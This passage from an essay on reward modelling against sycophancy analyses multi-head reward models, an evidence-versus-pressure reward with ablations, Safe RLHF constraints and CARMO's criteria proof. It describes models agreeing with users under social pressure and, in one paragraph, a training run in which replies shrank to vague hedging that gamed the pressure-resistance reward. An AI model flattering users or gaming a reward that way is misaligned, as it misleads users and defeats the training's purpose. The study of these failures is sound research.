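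The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Most report averages. For instance, joint training with Mistral 7B and 40,000 comparisons raised the attribute heads' score on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9. But the same paper also reports each head's average score gap between the right and the wrong reply on RM-Bench, so we can repeat the calculation used earlier for agreement. Half the sum of the gaps on easy and hard comparisons is the effect of being right, and half the difference (easy minus hard) is the effect of elaborate style.

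| Head | Being right, attributes only | Elaborate style, attributes only | Being right, joint training | Elaborate style, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.32 |

When the model learned from attribute grades alone, its correctness head gave plainer replies higher scores and did not respond to correctness. After joint training, the correctness head responded to correctness but not to style, and the complexity head did the reverse. I know of no better evidence that separate scores can track distinct values than this double dissociation between two heads of one model.

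But in the same table, after joint training, whether a reply is correct changes the helpfulness and correctness heads' scores by almost the same amount, as one would expect from their labels. RM-Bench could hardly separate the two, since its wrong replies are presumably less helpful too. The verbosity head appears to score shorter replies higher, which may only reflect a sign convention in the paper. These figures are also averages over widely varying pairs. On comparisons with matched styles, the correctness head's gap between right and wrong replies averages 0.43 with a standard deviation of about 0.82, so if the gaps are normally distributed, the head still scores the wrong reply higher about 30% of the time. RM-Bench also doesn't test agreement.

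### A reward that separates pressure from evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses training data made up of 800 groups of prompts. Each group has a question, an opinion and two opposing sets of evidence. One group asks whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One set of evidence describes a Finnish trial that supports the idea, and the other gives an estimate of its cost that counts against it. The user always favours the idea, but speaks as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate to vary the pressure. Each of the three levels of pressure is combined with each set of evidence, so a group yields six prompts.

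For each set of evidence, the model first answers without any pressure. This answer, the baseline, is what the reward compares later replies with. A small classifier estimates the probability that the baseline entails a reply, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | How the reward computes it |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − probability of contradicting the baseline |
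| Evidence fidelity | Probability that the baseline entails the reply |
| Position consistency | Entailment minus contradiction, only when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | Subtracts the probability that the user's opinion entails the reply, plus 1 for hedging |
| Factual correctness | Same formula as evidence fidelity, only for mathematics and physics |

For questions of opinion, the factual term drops out and its weight goes to pressure resistance. If every weight is 1 and the classifier is always certain, replies earn the following:

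| Reply | Evidence opposes the user | Evidence supports the user |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 4 | 2 |
| Contradicts the evidence | −2 | 0 |
| Hedges | 1 | 1 |

The reply that follows the evidence scores highest in both columns, which could never happen under a reward for agreement. Its margin is smaller when the user is right, because the penalty also applies to justified agreement. Shapira and colleagues' penalty avoids this because it applies only to agreement with false claims.

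Mohsin and colleagues tested whether the terms have different effects by removing them one at a time and retraining Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better for change under pressure and generic agreement, and higher is better for the other two measures.

| Term removed | Change under pressure | Match to evidence | Difference between opposing evidence | Generic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
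| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Evidence fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Each removal mainly damages one measure. At first sight this is just what separate scoring promises, but there are several reasons for caution:

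- The measures largely repeat the reward terms and use the same classifier. A policy that stops receiving reward for a term will tend to do worse on that term's own measure.
- Factual correctness and evidence fidelity have the same formula, so where both apply, their weights simply add up. Removing one of them is a change of weight and can't show that they are separate values.
- The untrained model's change under pressure was already 0.030. A warm-up stage of ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.143, and the full reward brought it back to 0.031. For this model, the resistance term mostly repaired damage from the warm-up.
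- The difference between opposing evidence is, by the paper's main definition, an average of probabilities, yet the paper reports −0.775 for it after the warm-up. An appendix defines the measure differently, and also treats a high match to evidence as a sign of ignoring the evidence.

A simpler measure is how often the model keeps the position it took without pressure. For Llama 3.1 on questions of opinion, this rose from 94.1% to 97.3% when the evidence supported the user and from 89.7% to 95.8% when it didn't. The improvement in these crossed cases was larger when the evidence didn't support the user, which is where it matters more, but it was still modest because the model rarely gave way to begin with.

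Tests from outside the training set avoid the circularity. On factual questions where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, training reduced sycophantic replies by about 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested (from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1, for example). But every suggestion in this test is wrong, so a model that had learned to distrust all suggestions would also improve. Training did not help when users described how much they had invested in their opinions, which is roughly the bread seller's situation.

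In an early run with no minimum length, the average reply had shrunk to fewer than 60 tokens by step 400 and was mostly hedging. None of the five separate reward terms required a reply to be substantive, and short, vague replies got the reward for resisting pressure because they seldom contradicted the baseline. Once every reply to a prompt was equally vague, their rewards were nearly equal, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues then set the reward to zero for replies under 60 words and added the warm-up and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

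### Separate models and a constraint

Developers can also train entirely separate models. In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues had people compare replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second. Training looks for the policy with

the highest average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ a limit

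In practice, the algorithm maximises helpfulness − λ × harm, and raises λ whenever average harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0, and one reply scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, while another scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for harm. The first reply scores higher overall only when λ is below 0.5. The limit applies to average harm, so a policy can still meet it while giving the first reply a quarter of the time and the second the rest of the time.

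Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness probably produce separate models, since the harmlessness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained did not predict helpfulness. As with the safety features in *SAFER*, this may not apply to honesty and flattery. The *Safe RLHF* evaluation compared average helpfulness and harmlessness.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues later applied constraints to over-optimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). Zhang and colleagues report that constrained methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings, and propose joint training as an alternative. A developer could still use a constraint to limit false agreement, given a cost model that detects it reliably.

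### Naming the values and settling conflicts

All of these methods need somebody to decide what to score. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of those criteria predicts better than a constant does.

In the agreement grid, one score is +1 if the user is right and −1 if not, and the other is +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't. If a reply that disagrees with a wrong user gives the right answer, correctness is the product of the two scores, since agreeing with a right user and disagreeing with a wrong one both give +1. When all four combinations are equally common, correctness has zero correlation with each score and with every weighted sum of them, even if a developer measures both scores perfectly.

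The proof establishes only that such a reward exists, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that it refutes fixed criteria in practice. Adding correctness to the list of criteria solves this particular case. A gate that favoured agreement when users are right and disagreement when they are wrong would also solve it, but the gate would then depend on judging correctness.

Their remedy is to have a language model write new criteria for each prompt and grade replies against them. This improved accuracy on RewardBench by 2.1%, again an average. It also lets a model choose the values, and the model can add validation to a criterion without being asked, as in the rubric for supportiveness.

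Even with sound criteria and labels, a system needs a rule for settling conflicts between values, and adding more heads doesn't provide one. ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from raters' choices, Mohsin and colleagues chose theirs by experiment, and a constraint needs a limit. The choice of rule hardly matters for calculating the margin on a box of bread, because any sensible rule puts correctness first. But if the bread seller writes "I'm close to giving up", the developer's rule has to set how much encouragement may soften the criticism of the forecast.
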